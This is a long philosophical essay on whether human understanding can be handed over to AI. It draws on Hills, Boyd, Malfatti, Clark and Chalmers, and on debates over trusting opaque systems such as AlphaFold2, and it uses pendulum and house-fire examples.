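# Can human understanding be handed over to AI, and which knowledge should people keep?

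## What is being handed over: information, knowledge, skill and understanding

People have long relied on others for answers they could not work out themselves, and on tools for mental work they did not want to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude now serve both purposes. They answer questions and also do the reasoning that a person would otherwise have done, for example when they write a program or draft a legal argument. When people hand over this work, does understanding go with it? If not, what have they lost? These questions are part of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, but they also face anyone who must decide what work to give to a machine in research, study or a profession.

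When someone accepts a correct answer from an AI, they now have a true belief and can act on it. Whether they have anything more depends on distinctions that the everyday phrase "knowing the answer" blurs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, most of the modern literature concerns knowledge that something is so, and epistemologists have only recently given much attention to understanding, which many people suspect is worth at least as much as knowledge and takes more intellectual sophistication.

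Information is the content of a sentence, table or file, whether or not anyone believes it. Roughly, a person who believes a piece of information correctly and on good grounds has knowledge that something is so, though philosophers disagree about what makes grounds good. Much of this knowledge comes from testimony, which means believing something on the basis of a person's word or a system's output. Almost everyone knows their date of birth this way. Knowledge why is knowing the reason for a fact or its cause, for instance that the bridge closed because of ice. A skill is an ability to do something reliably. It usually comes with practice, and people may be unable to put their skill into words, as most cyclists are. Understanding is a grasp of why something holds, and a person shows it by explaining the thing, applying it to new cases and saying what would change if conditions changed.

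### A pendulum and three people

The time a pendulum takes for one full swing, there and back, is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. For a length of 1 metre the formula gives about 2.0 seconds.

Anna knows by testimony, from a reliable source, that a 1-metre pendulum takes about 2.0 seconds to swing back and forth once. If someone asks her about a 4-metre pendulum, she can't work out the answer from that fact alone, and she may well guess 8 seconds.

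Ben has memorised the formula. If he can only recite it, he has one more piece of information than Anna. If he can also put numbers into it, he has a useful skill. He can correctly calculate that a 4-metre pendulum takes about 4.0 seconds and, once he has looked up the Moon's gravity (about 1.6 metres per second squared), that a 1-metre pendulum there takes about 4.9 seconds. A correct answer to a new case is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a person can get it just by applying a formula.

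Carla gets the same two answers another way. The period grows with the square root of the length, so a pendulum four times as long takes twice the time. The Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, so the period there is √6 times as long, or about 2.45 times. She can also explain where the formula comes from. When the pendulum hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity drives it back along its arc, and the angle changes according to θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ. The mass cancels out, so a heavier weight makes no difference. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. With θ in place of sin θ, the equation describes a motion that repeats every 2π√(L/g) seconds however wide the swing.

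That replacement is also why the formula fails for wide swings. At 90 degrees θ is 1.57 and sin θ is only 1, so the real pull is about 36% weaker than the simplified equation gives. The pendulum comes back late. A 1-metre pendulum released from 90 degrees takes about 2.4 seconds, where Ben, using his formula with perfect accuracy, will still answer 2.0. (At 20 degrees the error is under 1%, which is why the formula is worth having.)

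Suppose Ben looks up the reason and reads that the formula fails because the pull of gravity does not keep growing in proportion to the angle. He now has knowledge why, at least in the sense that he can state the cause. But if he cannot tell from it whether the true period is longer or shorter than 2.0 seconds, he has only learned another fact to repeat. Carla's understanding has limits too. She may not know how to evaluate the integral that gives the exact period at 90 degrees, and she could reasonably leave that to a computer. Understanding comes in degrees, and it does not require doing every calculation by hand.

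### Hills's list of abilities

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, has given the best-known account of what Carla has and Ben lacks. Hills set it out for moral questions in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and later applied it to understanding why in general. Let p be some fact and q the reason for it. Someone who understands why p can, in suitable circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
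2. explain why p in their own words;
3. conclude that p from the information that q;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion, p′, from q′ in a case that is similar but not the same;
5. give the right explanation, q, when told that p;
6. give the right explanation, q′, when told that p′.

Let p be the fact that a pendulum swings more slowly on the Moon, and q the fact that gravity there is weaker. Someone could do much of items 2, 3 and 5 by memorising the sentence "it is slower because gravity is weaker". Items 4 and 6 are harder to fake. An example of item 4 is working out that a pendulum swings faster in a lift accelerating upwards, because the effective gravity is stronger. For item 6, suppose someone reports that an old pendulum clock loses time in summer. Carla can work out that the metal rod has probably expanded in the heat, increasing L, even though the sentence about the Moon doesn't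 mention heat.

Sullivan, in *Understanding* (2018), denies that these abilities set understanding apart from knowledge. He agrees that they are part of understanding why, but argues that they are the same cognitive abilities people exercise in ordinary knowledge that something is so, and that they differ from the practical abilities in know-how. Morita reads Sullivan as holding that a person must already use Hills's abilities in order to know a proposition at all. Anna's case partly supports this, since even she can infer that ten swings will take 20 seconds. But she can do little beyond that, while Carla can do much more, and that difference remains whether one calls it a difference between knowledge and understanding or between less knowledge and more. Paulina Sliwa objects, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that Hills's list is too narrow for morality because it leaves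 out the role of first-hand experience. A separate dispute is whether a person can acquire these abilities just by being told things.

The list is useful to someone deciding what to give to an AI, whichever classification is right. It replaces a vague question ("Do I still understand this?") with things they can try to do.

### Offloading and delegation

Offloading means using something outside the head, such as notes, a calculator or an AI, to reduce mental work. Delegation means letting an AI do a whole task, including the reasoning. In *Offloading?*, an undated essay, the learning researcher Paul Kirschner complains that even leading scientists confuse the two. Someone who writes down the intermediate steps of a calculation frees working memory and goes on thinking, whereas someone who asks an AI to explain a concept or write code has, in Kirschner's word, outsourced the thinking and consumes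 the result.

The distinction is a good one, but Kirschner puts the calculator on both sides of it. Early in the essay it is a tool that supports thinking without replacing it. A few paragraphs later it is an example of outsourcing, alongside satellite navigation. This inconsistency suggests that the same device can be used either way. Hanchung Lee illustrates the point in *Don't Outsource Your Understanding* (2026). A person who types 67 × 420 into a calculator and gets 4 will notice the error if they know roughly how big the answer should be (70 × 400 is 28,000, and the exact product is 28,140). They have offloaded the arithmetic but kept a sense of the result. A person who enters the same calculation without that sense is doing something closer to delegation.

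Lee's contrasting case is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a motion containing citations an AI had invented. The firm's corrections listed more than forty errors, which opposing counsel had caught. In Lee's view, the lawyers had handed over both the work and the checking.

Checking and understanding often go together, but a person can check something without understanding it, so Lee is too quick to add that people learn and understand through checking. Anna can time ten swings with a stopwatch, get 20 seconds and confirm what she heard without getting any nearer to knowing why. Opposing counsel only had to look up the cases. In mathematics, a computer program can check every step of a proof that nobody can follow. A rule that someone must always verify the output would have saved Sullivan & Cromwell some embarrassment, but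 it would not by itself have preserved anyone's understanding.

A person can use AI to learn or use it instead of learning, even when the question typed in is the same. Carla might ask an AI about wide swings after working out for herself that the period should lengthen, then look for the flaw in her reasoning if the answer surprises her. Anna might ask the identical question, copy down 2.4 seconds and move on. Kirschner draws the line between having an AI criticise a draft and having it write the draft. Justin Skycak, in *Mental Outsourcing*, similarly advises using AI to check and challenge one's thinking, because people who leave all the thinking to it get the answer without the skill and cannot tell whether the answer makes sense. *Writing is thinking doing is learning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how spending years building a statistical model for fantasy football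 taught the writer a great deal that having AI build one quickly would not have.

None of this makes delegation a mistake. Kirschner is happy for an AI to draft a routine email. If someone only wants the email, the learning they miss is worth very little.

### From Plato to Karpathy

The worry behind these distinctions goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 370 BC. In it, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, the inventor of writing, who presents his invention to the Egyptian king Thamus as a potion for memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop exercising their memories, and that they will read many things without instruction and so acquire "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom" (1914 translation). Socrates adds that written words look intelligent but give the same reply every time someone questions them.

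These are separate charges, and some apply better today than others. The charge about memory concerns offloading, and few readers today would give up writing to remember more. Socrates's complaint that writing cannot answer questions does not apply to a chatbot, which will answer follow-up questions for as long as someone asks them. This, if anything, strengthens the charge about the appearance of wisdom, since a person with a fluent answer to every follow-up can keep up a discussion without understanding any of it. Plato also presents the opposite attitude. When Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, Socrates replies that people in simpler times were content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it spoke the truth. Someone who asks why it matters where a correct answer came from shares that attitude.

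The current form of the worry is the slogan "you can outsource your thinking but you cannot outsource your understanding". Many people, including the blogger dsebastien in *Understanding Bottleneck*, credit it to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. Karpathy attributes it to a tweet that he had been thinking about every other day, in an interview on stage at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) on 20 April, transcribed in Karpathy (2026), *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*. On 30 April Karpathy (2026) reposted the original on X, from an account called kache (@yacineMTB). The original is dated 4 February with no year, and X omits the year only for posts from the current year, so it was posted in 2026.

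This appears to be the first statement in those words, but the idea was already circulating. On the same day, Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reported from a gathering of software developers who worried that AI was leaving people with less understanding of the systems they build. Two weeks before Karpathy's interview, Patrick McClory (2026), in *You Can't Outsource Understanding*, made much the same point about computer infrastructure, arguing that when something breaks at two in the morning, it matters whether anyone understands it.

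The slogan is a weak argument because it defines neither thinking nor understanding. In *You Can Only Outsource The Thinking You've Already Thought*, Skycak objects that understanding is the product of thinking, so nobody can give away their thinking and keep their understanding. He concludes that people can outsource only the thinking they have already done. Taken literally, this is false, because people often hand over thinking they have never done and get something back, as the lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell did. It is more plausible as a claim about what people can hand over without losing understanding. dsebastien tries to defend the contrast by defining thinking as the work of listing options, drafting and summarising, and understanding as the model behind that work, including the reasons, the constraints and the ways things can fail. Carla has something close to this model. But much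 of what dsebastien calls thinking is also how people acquire such a model, so Skycak's objection still stands.

The word "cannot" in the slogan is harder to interpret than either noun. It may state a plain fact about persons. Jack Butcher observes in *Why Delegation Has Limits* that you can pay someone to read every book on swimming and you still can't swim. That is true, but in the same sense an AI's thinking is not my thinking either. People say they can outsource thinking because they wanted a product from it, such as an answer or a draft, which someone else can supply. On this reading, the slogan applies only where a person wants to be able to do or see something themselves, and it doesn't help them decide when to want that.

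Others use "cannot" to mean "should not". Lee's title is an instruction not to hand over understanding, which would be pointless if doing so were impossible. dsebastien argues that people who outsource understanding can no longer evaluate what the AI gives them. Anna's stopwatch shows that this is an exaggeration, but even if it were true, it would only be a drawback, which a person might sometimes accept.

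Karpathy has a different reason for keeping understanding. He finds himself becoming the bottleneck, because someone has to know what a project is for and how to direct the AI agents working on it. He admits to having forgotten the names of commands for handling tensors, the arrays of numbers inside a neural network, since the agents remember them. But he still needs to know that two tensors can be different views of the same stored numbers, or he will let the agents copy memory needlessly. In another project, an agent credited customers' payments by matching the email address on the payment to the one on the account, although people often use different addresses for the two. He had to see that each customer needed a permanent identifier. This is a good argument for keeping that kind of understanding now, but it depends on his judgment that language models do not excel at understanding, and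 he says nothing fundamental prevents their poor taste in code from improving.

The slogan's "you" also leaves open how much understanding is enough and how many people need it. On how much is enough, Simon Willison (2026) reports a modest standard from a July talk by Geoffrey Litt: a person needs a rich enough set of concepts to take part in moving the project forward. On how many people need it, Willison (2026) relates a story from Margaret-Anne Storey, who coached a student software team. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. One student who could explain this might have been enough for the team to make progress again.

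## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling, or kept in a device

If one student on Storey's team had understood the design, that student would still have had to get it across to the others. Philosophers disagree about what the others could have gained by being told. On what Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, calls the standard view, one person can give another knowledge by testimony, but giving them understanding is very difficult or even impossible. The argument behind this view applies equally when the source is an AI. With every step written out, it runs:

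1. A person can come to know that something is so by taking a reliable source's word for it.
2. To understand why it is so, a person needs their own grasp of how it depends on the reasons for it.
3. Taking a source's word for something does not give a person that grasp.
4. The source's grasp does not count as the person's own.
5. So a person who takes an answer on trust may know that it is correct, but does not thereby understand why.

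Premise 4 is obvious when the source is another person, but easier to dispute when the source is a device that someone carries all day and consults out of habit.

Kenneth Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes the argument's best-known supporters before rejecting it. Linda Zagzebski writes that a good teacher can at most "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student acquires it. Hills is more careful, saying that testimony is "not usually a good way" of acquiring understanding, which leaves room for exceptions. She also says that understanding why cannot be related to testimony in the same way as knowing why. For contrast, Boyd discusses Jenny, a tourist in Chicago who asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. If the directions are right, Jenny knows the way, although the passer-by did most of the mental work. Supporters of the argument think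 that nobody can do that much of the work of understanding for someone else.

### The child and the faulty wiring

Boyd takes another example from Duncan Pritchard. A father understands why his house burned down and, when his young son asks, tells him that the cause was faulty wiring. The boy can now name the cause, and he has it from a reliable source, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down.

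Suppose the fault was a loose joint behind a socket, with a resistance of 0.5 ohms, and a heater was drawing 10 amps through it. The joint would give off heat at a rate of I²R, the current squared times the resistance, which is 50 watts. That is about the power of a soldering iron, in a space the size of a pea. The father can work out three things that the boy can't. The joint would have stayed cold with the heater switched off, half the current would have produced a quarter of the heat, and a 16-amp circuit breaker would not have cut the power, because ordinary breakers respond to excessive current and 10 amps is not excessive.

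According to Carter and Gordon's *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, Pritchard holds the more general view that understanding why something is so always involves a "strong cognitive achievement", roughly a success that takes considerable skill or overcomes a real obstacle. The house fire example shows only that a true sentence from a reliable source can leave a hearer without understanding, which is a weaker claim. But the hearer in that example is a small child. If the father says "a loose joint behind the socket" to an electrician, she can answer all three questions at once.

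### Hearers who are ready

Boyd bases his reply on listeners like the electrician. He considers several ways understanding may differ from knowledge, such as whether it has to be true and whether a person can get it by luck, and finds that only the need to grasp what one understands is a serious obstacle to passing it on. He accepts that nobody can give their grasp of something to another person, but argues that a listener with the right background may do all the grasping needed just by making sense of the sentence.

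Some things are easy for almost anyone to understand from being told. Someone who hears that you play the video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square understands how to play it. In other cases, it depends on what the hearer already knows. Boyd imagines a boxer with years of experience against right-handed opponents who learns that beating a left-hander is just the same, except that you counter their left instead of their right. That may be all she needs, but a novice given the same advice would still have a lot of work to do. Boyd adds that knowledge also depends on the hearer's background, since someone who lacks the concepts in a sentence can only parrot it. He argues that this doesn't stop people from getting knowledge by testimony, so it shouldn't stop them from getting understanding that way either.

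A supporter of the standard view can answer that the boxer had already done the grasping in the gym. This answer has some merit. Suppose the electrician learns the next day that the fire investigator had mixed up two reports. She no longer knows that a loose joint burned down this house, but she still sees how a loose joint could burn down a house. So she got the fact from testimony but supplied the connection herself. Boyd can accept this and still say that she could not have understood why this particular house burned down until someone told her.

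A more serious problem is that Boyd credits his hearers with understanding without asking them further questions. A left-handed boxer stands the other way round, so the two fighters' front feet tend to get in each other's way. The boxer who gets the advice has understood it if she can work out from it that her footwork will have to change. Otherwise she has a rule, much as Ben has a formula. Boyd's examples are plausible because we assume his hearers could answer further questions well. For the same reason, a person can't tell from the feeling of having followed an explanation whether it has worked.

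In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), Sliwa argues that understanding is nothing more than knowing. If she is right, and people can get knowledge from testimony, it seems to follow that they can get understanding from it too. But Boyd points out a gap in this kind of argument. Testimony may be unable to provide some kinds of knowledge (some philosophers say this of moral knowledge), and understanding might be one of them.

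It may also be better to look at teaching over time than at a single sentence. In his chapter *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* (2020), John Greco argues that teachers do transmit understanding, through the extended testimony of ordinary education. The father could spend an afternoon with a battery and some thin wire, letting his son feel the wire get warm, and by evening the boy might be ready for the sentence that meant nothing to him that morning. Zagzebski would describe that afternoon as recreating the right conditions, while Greco would describe it as transmitting understanding. *The Social Fabric of Understanding* (Malfatti, 2025) goes further than either and treats understanding as a social achievement, because when people come to see something clearly, someone else has probably taught them or shaped their surroundings so that they were likely to succeed. That is a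 reason not to give the hearer all the credit, though the hearer still has something to do.

### What the hearer still has to do

Malfatti gives a useful account of that work. She represents what a person thinks at a given time as a web, which has two parts: the set of things the person believes or accepts, and the relations between them, such as one thing being evidence for another. To understand a fact is to make it fit into the web. When someone knows a fact but doesn't understand it, at least one of these is true:

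- they could not have derived the fact from the rest of their web;
- the fact contradicts something in the web;
- the fact is isolated, so they can't use it to infer or do anything.

Each of these calls for different help. A person may know that current heats a resistance, and that a loose joint has resistance, without having connected the two. They may only need to be told that the joint acts like a small heater. A homeowner who believes that circuit breakers prevent all electrical fires will stay puzzled until she gives that belief up. For the boy, the fact is isolated, and he needs a good deal of new information before he can connect "faulty wiring" to anything. The same sentence is a complete explanation for one hearer, contradicts what another believes, and means nothing to a third, so a good explainer has to find out which kind of hearer they are talking to.

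Unlike a book, a chatbot can ask what the reader already knows and try another explanation, but this helps only if the reader answers. Someone who types "why did my house burn down?" and copies the reply has given it little information about what they already know. Experiments are needed to find out whether students learn from AI tutors, and under what conditions.

Malfatti recognises that her account could seem too subjective and takes steps to strengthen it. This danger matters a lot with an AI, because a false explanation can fit a person's web of beliefs as easily as a true one. Suppose a chatbot replies that the loose joint drew so much current that the wires overheated. Most people have heard that too much current starts fires, so this will fit at once. But it is false, because the joint's extra resistance reduces the current, in this case from about 10.2 amps to 10 on a 230-volt supply.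 If a homeowner believes the explanation, she may install a more sensitive breaker and wrongly think that she is safe.

The electrician would reject the explanation immediately, but a reader who knows much less could also catch the error by asking what else would have to be true. If the joint drew too much current, the breaker should have tripped. If it didn't, something is wrong with the explanation or the breaker. To make this check, the reader has to work out a consequence that the AI didn't mention and compare it with something they can find out independently. That takes more than following the explanation, and it is the step people can most easily skip, because a clear explanation feels complete without it.

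### Explanations from a source that may not understand

People can learn from an AI without first settling whether AI systems understand anything, even though an AI that lacks understanding might seem unable to pass it on.

*Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti 2019) describes Lilith, a school science teacher whose principal asks her to teach a seminar on climate change. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and accurately explains to her students how greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet. Outside the classroom she denies all of it, believing that the warming is natural and will reverse by itself. On Malfatti's account, Lilith understands the theory, since she knows how its claims depend on each other and can draw conclusions from it, but she does not understand the warming itself, because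 she rejects the theory that explains it. Her students can still come to understand the warming from her. Malfatti concludes that a speaker can deliberately give others an understanding of the world that the speaker lacks, provided the speaker properly understands the theory that explains it.

So an AI doesn't have to believe what it writes for a reader to understand something by reading it. Malfatti's condition that the speaker understands the theory is harder to apply to an AI. We can test some of what she means, such as whether the system draws the right conclusions from a theory and applies it correctly to cases. But her condition concerns speakers who set out to produce understanding, and people also learn from printed pages, which don't understand anything. The reader needs a correct explanation that they can work with.

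Lilith's students also benefit from her sources, because she passes on an explanation that thousands of scientists have examined. An AI that explains Ohm's law is in a similar position. But when an AI explains a new result of its own, there may be no report to compare the explanation with, so readers have to rely more on their own checking.

This suggests a better way to trust an AI's explanation than believing it. *Trust and the epistemic goods* (2025), a Cardiff University blog post that draws on Malfatti's work, distinguishes trusting a doctor's statement that vaccines are safe from trusting Thucydides as a guide to why Sparta defeated Athens. In the second case, the reader tries out his reconstruction as a way of thinking about the war. A person can trust an AI in this way while staying ready to find that its explanation is wrong. Such trust is compatible with premise 2, because it gets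 the person to start grasping something for themselves.

### Otto's notebook

Everything so far assumes that understanding has to end up in the person's head. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to doubt assumptions of this kind. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells their central example, in which Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has a memory impairment, so he writes what he learns in a notebook and looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

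They base this on what they call the parity principle, which *Situated Psychology* quotes in full. The principle is that if something outside the head does a job we would readily count as part of thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of thinking.

Clark and Chalmers say this only of notebooks that meet certain conditions, which *Enacting Media* lists as reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility. Otto always has his notebook with him and rarely acts without it when he needs such information. He can find the address easily, and he believes it as soon as he reads it. Clark and Chalmers also consider a further condition, that the address is in the notebook because Otto consciously accepted it in the past, but they are unsure whether this is necessary.

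An AI on a phone is at least as accessible as the notebook, and some people rarely act without consulting it. It is less constant, because the same question can get a different answer tomorrow and the company that runs the system can replace it overnight. With an AI, people can meet the condition of immediate belief simply by being careless. Judging from the errors that reached the court, someone at Sullivan & Cromwell made the mistake of believing the AI's citations much as Otto believes his notebook. Otto's trust is reasonable because he wrote the entries. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot that much does their job worse, even though that trust makes the chatbot a better candidate for being part of their mind.

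An AI mostly fails the further condition about past acceptance. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that an AI generates or frames a belief in a way the user would not have done alone, rather than only passing on a belief that someone already holds. Otto's notebook, by contrast, contains only what Otto put there. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person directs from within and what a tool extends. The word leaves open whose work it is, but they are right that neither of the old descriptions fits well.

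Clark is relaxed about AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of what is coming. This seems right about human history, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a real mind must work unaided. But it doesn't follow that the person in a hybrid system understands everything the system can do.

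### Understanding with a device

Otto's notebook holds beliefs, but if the boy in the burned house wrote "faulty wiring" in a notebook, he would have an extended belief but understand no more than before. In *Where Is the Understanding?* (2015), Adam Toon draws on work on extended cognition to argue that understanding, too, is often spread across brain, body and world. An account like Hills's seems to lead easily to this view. If understanding is a set of abilities, and people have many abilities only when they have their tools, then some of their understanding may depend on tools.

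An AI is a much better candidate than a notebook for holding understanding, because it can answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance. Suppose Anna has an AI that is good at physics. If someone asks her how long a 1-metre pendulum takes to swing back and forth when released from 90 degrees, she can type in the question and answer "2.4 seconds". If they ask about 120 degrees, with a rigid rod in place of the string, she can answer "about 2.8". She can also read out a correct explanation. Anna and the AI together do better than Carla does alone.

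If the AI is withdrawn, Anna goes back to her stopwatch. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine the same thing happening to a whole society, which relies on an oracle for correct answers and cannot carry on without it. Withdrawing a device is a good test of how much people depend on it, but not of whose ability it was. Inga could lose her memory of the museum's address after a blow to the head, but the memory would still have been hers. Many mathematicians could not complete a long proof without paper, but no one thinks the paper understands the proof.

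Changing the device is more informative. If a fault makes the AI give 1.8 seconds for a release from 90 degrees, Anna reports 1.8 seconds. Carla, using the same AI, rejects the answer because she knows why a wide swing must take longer than 2.0 seconds. She would probably have accepted 2.3, since she can't do the exact calculation herself, so the ability is partly hers and partly the AI's. If Ben takes Anna's place and copies what he reads, the answers stay the same. Because the answers in Anna's case depend on the AI and not on who reports them, there is good reason to say that the ability there belongs to the AI.

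A defender of extended understanding may object that this is unfair to Anna. If someone secretly altered Inga's memory, she would confidently walk to the wrong street, and nobody would conclude that the memory wasn't hers. This is true, so being open to undetected alteration isn't enough to make something foreign. Malfatti's web suggests another difference between Anna and Carla. What Carla gets from the AI has to agree with what she thinks about gravity and clocks, and it can change what she thinks about them. Anna's answer is isolated from her other beliefs, so it doesn't clash with anything, and she won't use it unless someone asks her the question again.

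The parity principle leads to the same result. If the AI were inside Anna's skull, the right words would come into her mind when someone asked about a pendulum. If those words meant as little to her as they do on a screen, few people would say that she understands pendulums, and moving the AI back outside would not help. If the inner AI instead shaped what she noticed and expected, so that she saw for herself why a clock was running slow, it would be natural to say that she did understand. By parity, an outside device connected to the rest of her thinking in the same way should count too.

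In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that people should treat AI as part of the self, and they describe a "symbiotic" form of thinking in which a person and an AI constrain each other. Carla and her computer are a modest example. One measure of this coupling proposed in the paper is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, which is how much you can learn about one from the other. This would not show whether they constrain each other, because if Anna copies every answer, her decisions match the AI's perfectly and the measure is as high as it can be. The paper also proposes measuring how far a person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. That would at least separate Anna from Carla when the AI is wrong, but it would also give a high score to someone who was merely stubborn.

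### Which premise to give up

People who think that telling can produce understanding have to give up premise 3, that taking a source's word does not supply a grasp. They can do this without much difficulty if they limit their claim to hearers who are ready. Sliwa's opponents may ask what the boy lacks, if not a grasp, and she can answer that he lacks a lot of further knowledge about current and heat. Supporters of the standard view can keep a narrower premise, that taking someone's word does not supply a grasp unless the hearer does something more with it or has the background to make that unnecessary. This version seems true, but it gives them an argument only against accepting an AI's explanation and stopping there, not against learning from one.

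People who think that understanding can extend into a device have to give up premise 4, that the source's grasp does not count as the person's own. If they give it up completely, they have to say that Anna understands pendulums while her subscription lasts, and that an update can change what she understands while she is asleep. These are serious drawbacks, though some may accept them. Those who keep the premise without any exceptions must say that nothing an expert can do only with paper or software belongs to the expert's understanding, which would mean that most experts understand less than we suppose. Heidari and Mohseni keep a form of premise 4 for whole communities. They accept that understanding can be spread over many people, none of whom has all of it, but not that it can reside in a system that cannot pass it on to humans.

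The most defensible position slightly weakens both premises. People can gain understanding from an explanation if they are prepared for it, and a device can be part of someone's understanding if its output is connected to the rest of what they think, so that each can correct the other. Delegation usually meets neither condition, because the person hands over the reasoning and accepts the answer without thinking further about it. In that case, the original argument holds.

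## Relying on an expert and relying on an AI

A defender of delegation can accept this conclusion and ask why it matters, since people don't understand most of what they rely on. They take pills without being able to explain the chemistry and cross bridges without knowing what holds them up. Scientists depend on each other's work in much the same way. If it is reasonable to rely on a human expert like this, why would it be unreasonable to rely on an AI that is right at least as often?

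Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on others for beliefs whose grounds one cannot check oneself. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, credits John Hardwig with starting the current debate about its place in science in 1985. As she presents it, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Teams produce much of modern science, and no member of a team could vouch for the whole of a result.
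2. So each member's grounds for believing the result include trust in colleagues whose work that member has not checked and often couldn't check.
3. Then either only the team knows the result, or a single person can know it even though trust replaces part of the evidence.
4. Either way, much scientific knowledge depends on people being trustworthy.

In a later paper, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". He was writing about people, but the defender of delegation adds that anyone who may accept an expert's word without checking it may also accept the word of an equally reliable AI.

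Suppose Dora, a biologist, needs to know the shape of an enzyme. She could ask Emil, a crystallographer, who would grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. Or she could give the enzyme's amino acid sequence to AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. She can't check either answer herself.

### Trust and track records

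Koskinen thinks that these two kinds of dependence differ, because trust is more than reliance. If Dora's freezer breaks down, it disappoints her. If Emil makes up his data, he betrays her. Koskinen argues from this distinction, which she takes from the philosopher Annette Baier:

1. Scientists may depend on work they can't check only if they have good grounds for trusting the people responsible for it.
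2. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards someone who can answer for their actions.
3. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they can trust a person who does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Nobody can fully grasp how some AI systems reach their results, and the systems cannot answer for them.
5. So scientists who depend on such a system have nobody to trust in the required way.

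The fourth step is about more than Dora's own lack of understanding. Boge describes a scale of opacity that he developed with Paul Grünke, extending earlier work by Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know some of the elements that matter, essentially opaque to someone who can't know them all, and fundamentally opaque if no one can. Emil's methods are opaque to Dora, but she could ask another crystallographer about them. No one could explain AlphaFold2's inner workings to her, not even the people who built it.

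Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. His reply, set out in steps, is:

1. Biologists can reasonably rely on AlphaFold2.
2. Nobody understands everything that AlphaFold2 picked up in training.
3. So people can reasonably rely on an opaque system without trusting someone who understands it.
4. What they need is compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the context at hand, and trustworthy researchers who have done the testing properly.
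5. Neither requirement is new, so opaque AI raises no new problem for the philosophy of shared knowledge.

The evidence for AlphaFold2 is unusually good. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes CASP, a competition held every two years in which research groups predict protein structures. Other scientists have already found these structures by experiment but not yet published them, so the groups can't look up the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold2 predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experimental methods would have. It was less accurate on the rest, so Dora should also check the confidence score the program gives for each part of its prediction.

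Ortmann seems to be right about knowledge. If AlphaFold2 is reliable for enzymes like Dora's, she can learn the shape from it, just as Anna learned the period of a pendulum from a reliable source. But his fourth step still requires trust in people. Dora doesn't have to trust someone who understands AlphaFold2, but she must trust the organisers of CASP to keep the answers secret and mark the predictions honestly, and they could betray her. This is still easier to meet than Koskinen's requirement, because the organisers only need to understand proteins.

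Other philosophers disagree about how new this kind of reliance is. Ross, whose view is close to Ortmann's, argues in *AI and the expert* (2022) that the way laypeople successfully rely on experts can serve as a model for relying on some opaque AI. Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the kind of AI AlphaFold2 uses, but thinks their grounds are new because they differ from the grounds for trusting instruments or experts. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge and concludes that such knowledge can be strongly opaque. To allow for this, it adopts an account on which scientific knowledge does not have to be in any individual's head. None of them denies that Dora may use the prediction.

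Durán (2025) lists three sources of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: its technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes through which a community comes to regard it as reliable. His list covers how people specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm. Together, these sources are better evidence than a test score alone, which proves less than it seems to. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent test cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to fall below 5%, n has to be about 3/p. It takes about 300 correct answers in a row to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. Even then, the result applies only to cases like the ones in the test. When a mistake would be disastrous, or the situation is new, there may not be 3,000 similar cases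 to test.

### What Dora can ask Emil

Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they object to Ortmann that science also aims at understanding. When Dora depends on Emil, the understanding she lacks still exists in the scientific community, and people can question the person who has it. When she depends on an AI's output that no human understands, the community lacks that understanding too.

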